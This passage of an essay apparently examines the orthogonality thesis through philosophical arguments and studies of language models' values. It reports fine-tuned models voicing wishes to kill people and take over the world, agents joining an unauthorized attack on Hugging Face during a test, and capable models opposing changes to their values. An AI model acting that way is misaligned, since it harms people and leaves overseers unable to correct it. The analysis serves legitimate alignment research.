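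Even so, Armstrong doesn't claim to have proved the thesis for agents that people could build, only to have made it more likely. He says the thesis is mainly useful to designers as a warning that high intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals.

### Gewirth and the rights of other agents

Kornai (2014), in *Bounding the impact of AGI*, hopes to show that sufficiently rational machines must respect other agents. He relies on an argument from the philosopher Alan Gewirth's 1978 book *Reason and Morality*. In simplified form, any agent has to reason like this:

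1. I act voluntarily for some purpose.
2. That purpose is good, by my own definition of "good".
3. I need freedom and well-being to act for any purpose at all.
4. My freedom and well-being are therefore necessary goods.
5. I therefore have a right to them.
6. Other agents have the same right, for the same reason.
7. Every agent therefore has a right to freedom and well-being.

Kornai compares Gewirth's argument with a theorem. No machine can square the circle with a ruler and compass, however intelligent it is and whatever it wants. If Gewirth's argument were equally secure, no machine that understood it could consistently deny that others have rights. Kornai says that utility is "entirely irrelevant" here, so he has deliberately avoided the economists' frame. He also relates Gewirth's conclusion to Kant's categorical imperative, so a defender of orthogonality could ask whether a Kantian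 education makes the argument seem better than it is.

The weakest step is from needing something to having a right to it. A chess player needs her king to stay in the game, but she doesn't think her opponent has a duty to spare it. Similarly, a paperclip maximizer could recognize that it needs electricity without believing that anyone owes it any. If it never claims a right for itself, it doesn't contradict itself by denying one to us. Gewirth devoted much of his book to answering objections, including that there are no such rights, but many philosophers remain unconvinced. Kornai quotes Kai Nielsen's opinion that Gewirth's central thesis "just has to be wrong", but the quotation doesn't identify the mistake.

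Kornai accepts that the argument isn't yet a theorem and proposes turning it into a proof that a computer can check, which would be a big job. He notes that checking one famous theorem about finite groups took 15 people six years, though many worked part-time, and mathematicians write far more formally than philosophers do.

Even a complete proof might not protect us. Kornai worries that machines wouldn't recognize humans as agents, just as people once thought goldfish were too forgetful to be agents. He concedes that a machine could tolerate a contradiction, since people often do, but hopes that more rational machines would restrain less rational ones.

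Gewirth's conclusion also limits what agents may do but leaves their final goals open. A machine that accepted it could still have making paperclips as its only final goal, provided that it left other agents their freedom and well-being. If Gewirth is right, highly rational agents could be safe without sharing any final goals. Kornai says that a flawless version of Gewirth's argument would "trump" the orthogonality thesis for machines able to understand it, but it would do more to defeat the argument that intelligent machines are dangerous than to defeat the thesis itself.

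### Whether a superintelligence would discover what matters

The most direct argument for convergent ends begins with moral realism. In *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* (2023), the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog argues that if some things really are worth pursuing, a vastly intelligent machine would find out which, and would pursue them if it were fully rational. The machine would have to learn a lot of mathematics to take over the world, and he sees no reason why it could discover mathematical truths but not moral ones. The 2026 paper *Against Coercion* relies on a similar comparison with mathematics.

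Bentham's Bulldog thinks that imagining a brilliant paperclip maximizer does little to prove the orthogonality thesis. We can also imagine a genius who reasons perfectly about everything except evolution, which he rejects. But we wouldn't expect a superintelligence to be like that, because someone who reasons well in general will usually reason well about evolution too. The comparison is effective against people who believe the thesis only because they can easily imagine a paperclip maximizer.

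He is 85 per cent confident in moral realism but only about 50 per cent confident that the orthogonality thesis is false, because the argument needs other premises as well. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is an 80 per cent chance that a superintelligence would discover moral truths if they exist, and a 75 per cent chance that discovering them would change its goals. The probability that the argument succeeds is then

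0.85 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.51

A reader who puts the last probability at 25 per cent gets 0.17 instead. Two people who agree about moral realism can therefore still disagree about the thesis if they disagree about whether moral knowledge would motivate a machine.

Bentham's Bulldog at one point raises the probability he gives moral realism to 92.5 per cent. He reasons that if realism is false then nothing matters, so we should perhaps bet that it's true. Yudkowsky made much the same argument as a teenager. Such a bet may be a reason to act as if there were moral truths, but it isn't evidence that there are any, and a machine can't discover truths that don't exist.

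A reader replying to *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* compares moral assumptions with Euclid's assumption about parallel lines, which seemed undeniable for centuries until mathematicians found consistent geometries without it. A machine might likewise start from different assumptions about what is valuable and reason perfectly without ever reaching a contradiction that would lead it to our values. If so, comparing morality with mathematics supports the convergent-ends view less than it first appears to.

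Another reader says a machine could learn which norms are true and ignore them, as psychopaths seem to do. Bentham's Bulldog answers that a fully rational person who didn't care about pain on future Tuesdays would see that this was irrational and start to care. He adds that even clever psychopaths care about their own suffering. But a machine might not be able to suffer, and "fully rational" here means more than being good at planning. To defeat the orthogonality thesis, he would have to show that anything good at planning and prediction would also be rational in this fuller sense.

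His argument uses none of the three frames, and he rejects Hume's theory outright. The argument mainly concerns the tendency version, because he asks what a machine would come to value as people made it more intelligent. Posts on LessWrong were still linking to it in April 2026.

### Education as moral improvement

In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson objects to what he calls the "practical version" of the orthogonality thesis. In a passage that Bentham's Bulldog quotes, he says that anyone who accepts it can't see education and knowledge as a means to "moral betterment". He argues that, to deceive us, a paperclip maximizer would have to master moral philosophy better than any human, yet never use that knowledge to question its own goal. Aaronson grants that this is possible but denies that it's trivial.

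The obvious counterexample to Aaronson's claim is the educated Nazi. Aaronson replies that most Nazi academics were second-rate and resented their better colleagues, and that the physicists Werner Heisenberg and Pascual Jordan were among the few exceptions. Exceptions don't refute a claim about tendencies, but his reply isn't a systematic comparison. Kornai mentions that crime rates fall as intelligence rises, which seems to support Aaronson. But intelligent people also have better legal ways to make money, so they could commit fewer crimes without having better final goals.

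A reader of *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* answers Aaronson with the example of a child who steals. When she learns that stealing makes the victim suffer, she may stop because she already cares about other people, whereas a psychopath who learns the same thing may keep stealing. On this account, education improves people by showing them how to act on moral goals they already have.

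This reply is close to Hume's theory, since what the child learns affects her only through a desire she already has, so someone who distrusts her Humean training has a reason to look for another. She might point out that even if education sometimes gives people entirely new concerns, people are born with a capacity for sympathy, which a machine may lack. Aaronson's objection is therefore some evidence that knowledge improves people, but much weaker evidence that it would improve a machine without sympathy.

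Aaronson returned to the subject in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a blog post named after Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book. He wrote that Yudkowsky and Soares had seen further ahead than he had, and announced a public debate with Soares about the orthogonality thesis, which he called "one of the crucial underpinnings" of their case.

### Two meanings of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept the orthogonality thesis in one sense but deny that it helps show AI is dangerous. They reconstruct the argument for danger from two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be beyond human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each.

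In "Existential risk from AI and orthogonality: Can we have it both ways?", Müller and Cannon argue that the case for existential risk from AI uses "intelligence" in two senses. The premise that a machine could escape our control requires general intelligence, the broad kind that people have. The other premise, the orthogonality thesis, is about instrumental intelligence, which only finds ways to reach a given goal. If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, they doubt that the machine would be dangerous enough, since a superhuman Go program looks for good moves and knows nothing about the world beyond the board. If both premises are about general intelligence, they doubt the orthogonality thesis, because people can reflect on their goals and change them, and a generally intelligent machine should be able to do the same.

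Müller and Cannon imagine a greatly improved Go program. People who warn about AI expect it to realize that it can't win if someone switches it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. They don't expect it to realize that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon think this distinction is arbitrary, because a program that can reason beyond the game and think of bribery should also be able to ask whether its goal is worth having.

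Müller and Cannon connect the instrumental sense of intelligence with decision theory and AIXI, which leaves no room for an agent to revise its reward function. Their point resembles the counter-debunking argument, because it suggests that writers on AI overlook the possibility of changing goals when they reason with models that don't include it. But Müller and Cannon object to how the argument for danger uses the word "intelligence", and they make no claim about what caused anyone's belief.

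Müller and Cannon also overstate the orthogonality thesis by taking it to deny any connection between intelligence and the ability to reflect on goals. Bostrom's thesis allows a machine to reflect at length on its goal of making paperclips and still keep that goal. Müller and Cannon point out that people sometimes revise their goals after reflection, but to refute the possibility version they would have to show that every sufficiently intelligent agent does so, and always in the same direction.

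They do consider that a machine might understand what is right and still not be motivated to do it. They reply that this assumption needs its own defence, and that the argument for danger would then no longer need the orthogonality thesis. The first point is fair, but the second is puzzling, because the thesis is that a highly intelligent machine could understand morality and still pursue paperclips.

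### Häggström's reply

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström argues that one kind of intelligence is enough for both premises. He can't think of any aspect of intelligence that wouldn't help an agent reach some goal, so he treats all intelligence as instrumental. He agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goals, and leaves open how often it would.

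He doubts that reflection would change them. Suppose a paperclip maximizer wonders whether it should protect ecosystems instead. It needs a standard for comparing the two goals, and until it changes its mind, that standard is the number of paperclips. It therefore asks which goal would lead it to produce more paperclips, and usually it will keep the goal it has. The exceptions are threats and bargains like those Miller and colleagues described.

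Häggström answers the point about the Go program similarly. The program could consider the statement that killing all humans has negative utility. But if "negative utility" means winning fewer games of Go, the statement is false, and a more intelligent machine is better at rejecting false statements. We don't think a machine is limited because it can't conclude that the moon is made of green cheese, and the same reasoning applies to the Go program.

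This reply depends on two of the suspect frames. Häggström measures utility by the agent's own goal, as an economist would. He also assumes, with Hume and against Nagel, that only an agent's existing goal can give it a reason to change. He admits that his reasoning would mostly fail if moral truths exist and motivate any sufficiently intelligent agent that learns them. His reply therefore offers no independent support for the thesis to someone who has stopped trusting both frames.

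A more modest reply, which avoids the problem, is that general intelligence doesn't guarantee moral change in humans. Some people read an argument against eating meat, can't find anything wrong with it, and still eat meat. They question their goals, but their behavior stays the same. Müller and Cannon haven't shown that higher levels of intelligence would guarantee moral change either.

### Between one goal and any goal

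Häggström ends with a suggestion from Armstrong that allows a middle position. Suppose a machine's goal may change as the machine reflects, until it settles. If the orthogonality thesis is true, the machine could settle on almost any goal. If there is a single true morality that every intelligent agent discovers and obeys, every such machine settles on the same goal. But there might be a moderate number of goals that a machine could settle on.

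Suppose a machine's concern for human beings is a number between 0 and 1, and each round of reflection moves it halfway towards whichever end is nearer. A machine that starts at 0.6 moves to 0.8, then 0.9, and ends up caring about us completely. One that starts at 0.4 moves to 0.2, then 0.1, and ends up not caring at all. Nearly every goal is unstable in this example, so the orthogonality thesis is false for machines that reflect for long enough. But intelligence doesn't make these machines good. Whether they end up caring about us depends on whether their designers start them above 0.5.

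Refuting the thesis would therefore not establish the convergent-ends view.

### Which arguments survive without the frames

Someone who gave up all three frames could no longer use the AIXI designer argument or Häggström's account of why a machine keeps its goal. She could still argue from the variety of human motives and from the oracle, but these support only the possibility version of orthogonality. None of the arguments for orthogonality here shows that greater intelligence leaves the chance of good goals unchanged in the machines people actually build.

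| Argument | Version it concerns | Suspect frame | Best reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI could design an agent with any goal | Possibility | Reinforcement learning | There may be no efficient design for it to find |
| Denying the thesis means accepting very strong claims | Possibility | None | They follow from the first claim, which may be true |
| Human motives vary enormously | Possibility | None | The variety might shrink above human intelligence |
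| A simple program could force a clever agent to pursue any goal | Possibility | None | The clever part wants only to survive |
| An oracle could advise an agent with any goal | Possibility | None | A good enough oracle might have aims of its own |
| Every rational agent must respect others' rights | Possibility | None, but close to Kant | Needing something doesn't give anyone a right to it |
| A superintelligence would discover what is worth pursuing | Mainly tendency | None | It might know what is right and not care |
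| Education makes people better | Tendency | None | People start with sympathies that a machine may lack |
| A machine clever enough to be dangerous could question its goals | Possibility | None | It could question them and keep them |
| A machine would judge any new goal by its present one | Mainly possibility | Economics and Hume | It might recognize a reason its present goal doesn't supply |

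## Observations of trained AI systems

Researchers can put moral questions to a large language model and see how it responds without first accepting any theory of utility, reward or motivation. Language models can also provide evidence for or against the tendency version of the orthogonality thesis, for which the philosophical arguments offered little support. However, most of the studies record models' answers, and a model that gives a kind answer may not have kindness as a final goal.

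### Narrow training with broad effects

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o further training, called fine-tuning, on a small set of examples that taught it to write computer code with security flaws. As Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) recount in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, the model then expressed a willingness to kill people and a desire to take over the world when answering questions unrelated to code. No training example contained anything like this. The model gave such answers 20 per cent of the time on eight questions that the researchers had picked out afterwards as interesting. On 48 questions they had chosen in advance, the rate was only 6 per cent, which is a better guide to how the model usually behaved.

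Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open models. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, then asked both to complete 240 unfinished sentences. One began "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". The copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while the copy trained on insecure code wrote that it would hunt the person down with a gun.

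Only two of the 12 open models became clearly worse in both training runs, and they were among the largest. Across all 13 models, the correlation between size and the severity of the effect was 0.67. The effect usually appeared late in training. The researchers could avoid it by stopping early, and the models still learned 93 per cent of the coding task on average.

Other researchers have found similar effects in newer models and with other subjects. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that training on insecure code made all four tested models less aligned. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), narrow training on medicine led to misaligned answers on other subjects 26.8 per cent of the time, compared with 34.5 per cent for finance and 27.3 per cent for sports.

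These experiments modestly support the possibility version. A few thousand examples were enough to make a fluent, knowledgeable system express terrible aims, despite what it had learned about ethics. But the models are far from superintelligent, and a model that outputs a wish to take over the world may not be pursuing that goal. For the tendency version, the correlation with size suggests that greater ability doesn't protect a model from bad training, but it doesn't show how many developers will train their models badly.

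The experiments also count against the idea that one goal can be replaced without affecting the others. The researchers tried to change one habit and changed the model's behavior in general, which fits Heylighen's claim that language models absorb values along with knowledge. If a model's values are connected, some combinations of goals will be much easier to build than others.

### Misconduct by capable agents

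In August 2026 METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, reported that about 700 OpenAI agents had joined an unauthorized attack on the company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. If good conduct came automatically with the ability to plan and carry out a complicated attack, these agents would have refused to take part.

But the convergent-ends view is about *sufficiently* intelligent agents, and its defenders can say that the agents in this incident were not intelligent enough. A clever ten-year-old who steals is poor evidence of how she will behave at forty. The agents may also have wanted only to do well in the test, since reinforcement learning strengthens habits that earn rewards, and a more intelligent agent might care about other things. The incident therefore counts against the convergent-ends view only if the view applies to systems at today's level. Its defenders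 should say in advance how intelligent an agent must be for the view to apply, because otherwise they can explain away any future misconduct in the same way.

### Consistent and erratic failures

Both the orthogonality thesis and the convergent-ends view are about agents that have final goals. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested whether language models fail like agents pursuing the wrong goal or just fail erratically. They split a model's error into two parts:

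error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the right one, and variance is how much its results differ from each other. Suppose three heaters should keep a room at 20 degrees. The first always heats it to 23, so its error is 3², or 9, all from bias. The second heats it to 17 half the time and 23 the other half. Its average is right, so its error, also 9, is all variance. The third alternates between 20 and 26, which gives a bias of 3, a variance of 9 and a total error of 18. Hägele and colleagues call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It is 0 for the first heater, 1 for the second and 0.5 for the third.

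Researchers gave science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety to several models, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o4-mini, and usually collected at least 30 answers to each. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the more of its error came from variance between its answers. This was true even when they compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. When they asked Sonnet 4 about being disconnected, it responded differently almost every time.

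The effect of model size was less clear. In the Qwen3 family, larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions but tended to make less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these networks got larger, their bias fell much faster than their variance, which suggests that they learned what to aim for sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily.

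Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a bad goal. They caution that their tasks had well-specified targets. If developers reward the wrong thing, a more capable model may pursue it more consistently. An exam is also a poor way to discover a hidden final goal, because a paperclip maximizer and a benevolent AI could make the same mistakes in physics.

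The study mainly affects the tendency version. If a model has no stable final goals, it makes little sense to ask whether greater intelligence has improved them. But the findings don't favor the convergent-ends view, since an erratic model hasn't acquired good goals either. They also don't affect the possibility version, because other machines could still be consistent.

### Preferences that grow more alike

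In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) found results closer to what the convergent-ends view predicts. They gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and asked which the model preferred, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They presented each pair in both orders, then looked for the utility function that best predicted the choices.

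Mazeika and colleagues found that a utility function predicted the choices of more capable models better than those of less capable ones. The largest models had circular preferences, such as preferring tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, in fewer than 1 per cent of the sets of three outcomes that the researchers checked. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. More capable models also had utilities more similar to one another's, which the researchers call "utility convergence".

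This is evidence about the tendency version, but not all the values the models shared were good. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. More capable models were generally more averse to gaining power by force. But they were also more opposed to having their values changed, which would make any bad values harder to correct.

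The method also relies on one of the suspect frames. A model that can answer only "A" or "B" cannot report the sort of preferential gap that Thornley described. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare the value of lives in 11 countries. It favored some countries over others when it had no neutral option, but answered "No preference" every time when it had one. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer that two options were equal or that it depended. When the researchers asked directly about preferences, the share of such answers ranged from 48.2 to 100 per cent. A defender of forced choices could reply that developers trained the models to give neutral answers to be polite, and that forcing a choice reveals their underlying preferences, which the experiments don't rule out.

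*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) tested the fitted preferences in another way, using the principle that if you prefer A to B, you should normally also prefer an improved version of A to B. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 statements, from least to most desirable, and compared every version with 30 other statements. A coherent model should never choose a better version less often than a worse one. On average, the models met this standard in only 59.5 per cent of the comparisons. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning switched on, met it in 80.1 per cent.

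Larger models were not reliably more coherent, as the results for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 family show:

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The test is strict because a single small dip counts as a failure, and most models tended to choose the better versions more often. Failing it therefore shows that a model's preferences are imperfect, not that the model has none.

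Hägele and colleagues found that longer reasoning went with more erratic errors, which seems to contradict the benefit of reasoning. But they also found that a larger reasoning allowance made errors slightly more consistent in most of their models. Perhaps reasoning helps, but an unusually long attempt is a sign that the model is struggling.

The preferences a model states may have little influence on what it does, even when they are coherent. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), researchers told models that if their work won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. They compared outcomes the model had ranked high with ones it had ranked low, and reported a gap between the models' utilities and their behavior. A utility function that predicts a model's answers may therefore not describe a goal the model works towards.

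### Whether more capable models have better values

According to the review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), larger models generally come closer to desirable human values, though there are exceptions among models from different periods or with different training. But *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) compared models of different sizes in three families and found no systematic relationship between size and willingness to accept limits on human rights. *Value Portrait* (2025) found that most of 44 models prioritized benevolence, security and self-direction, and that two OpenAI reasoning models scored higher on benevolence than the company's other models.

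The positive results are some evidence against the tendency version, because they suggest that more capable models give better answers to ethical questions. But more capable models are also better at working out which answers people approve of, and their developers have usually tried to make them give those answers. The improvement may therefore reflect better values or just greater skill at giving approved answers.

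### Shared text and developers' choices

Language models learn from much of the same human writing, and developers then train them to behave in chosen ways. Either could make models agree even if none had reached a moral truth by reasoning. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that shared training data drives the convergence they observed. If so, agreement among the 23 models may be little better evidence of a moral truth than a single model's opinion.

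Models trained on older writing show how strongly the training text affects what they write. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes models trained only on Polish texts from before 1918. When two of them were prompted with a phrase about "the Jewish question", the smaller produced an antisemitic stereotype of a Jewish tavern-keeper, and the larger invented population figures in the style of a demographic report. The prompt invited such responses, and the larger model wrote an ordinary birth notice when given a neutral opening. Similarly, *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a classical Chinese model that reproduces its sources' views on gender, ethnicity and social rank. These models are small, so they don't show how a superintelligence would respond to the same texts.

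The influence of developers is harder to measure. In *Deep Value Benchmark* (2025), two models from the same developer gave the same answer 76.84 per cent of the time, and two from different developers 72.2 per cent. The small difference could mean that developers have little influence, or that they all train their models towards similar values. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) found that the most capable models have the most stable values, but that these values differ between successive releases in the same family. Such differences would be expected if each round of training changed the values, but are harder to explain if the models' values had already converged on a fixed moral truth.

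Models can also converge where there is probably no objective truth to find, such as which sentences in a text are most worth picking. Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026), in *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, compared the sentences that models and human readers picked out of texts. Two models from 2024 agreed with each other 1.4 times as much as two readers did, and two from 2026 agreed 4.4 times as much. Growing agreement about values could likewise have an ordinary cause, rather than showing that models are discovering objective truths about values.

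### An observation that would separate the explanations

Researchers could test whether reasoning makes models agree by training two series of models on texts with very different values. One series would learn only from writing from before 1913, and the other from modern writing. Each series would include models of increasing ability, and the researchers would teach them to answer questions without teaching them which moral answers to give.

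If shared data explains the agreement between today's models, more capable models in each series should reproduce the values of their own texts more faithfully, and the two series should stay apart. If reasoning explains it, they should move closer together as they become more capable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the researchers measure agreement from 0 to 100 with the claim that a husband should control his wife's property:

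| Explanation | Old texts, weak to strong model | Modern texts, weak to strong model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared data | 70 to 75 | 15 to 5 | 55 to 70 |
| Reasoning | 70 to 30 | 15 to 5 | 55 to 25 |

The old texts would include some critics of the practice, such as John Stuart Mill. If a strong model agreed with Mill even though most of the authors in its training data did not, that would be better evidence of reasoning than agreement with the majority. The researchers should also ask about matters of taste, because if the two series converged just as quickly on those, the convergence would probably have nothing to do with moral truth.

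Even a clear convergence would support the convergent-ends view only for machines that learn from people. Humans would have written all the texts, and a model could pick up their shared capacity for sympathy from either collection. A machine that had never read human writing might reason equally well and end up with different values, so the convergence would not refute the possibility version of the orthogonality thesis.

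Researchers have already built some of the models they would need. Talkie is a language model with 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), trained on English texts published before 1930. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) had 240 people talk with either Talkie or OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and predict its moral judgements. Participants who talked with Talkie became less inclined to think that people used to be more moral. But the experiment measured the participants' views, and the two models differ in much more than the dates of their training texts, so it can't show whether data or ability explains any difference in the models' moral judgements.

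Modern ideas are also difficult to keep out of models trained on historical texts. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) report in *A Language Model from 1913* that Talkie can name the American president of 1936, although its training texts should end in 1930. In the later training of their own model, TypewriterLM, they used answers taken from historical documents, with almost no words that weren't in the source passage. This reduces the risk that the model will pick up a modern chatbot's values.

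The larger problem is that these models are not yet very capable. On a set of easy multiple-choice science questions, TypewriterLM answered 43.3 per cent correctly and Talkie 55.8 per cent, while Qwen3-4B, a smaller modern model, answered 77.4 per cent correctly. If researchers ran the experiment now and the values of the two series did not converge, a defender of convergent ends could reasonably say that the models trained on old texts weren't intelligent enough to reason their way out of the values in those texts.
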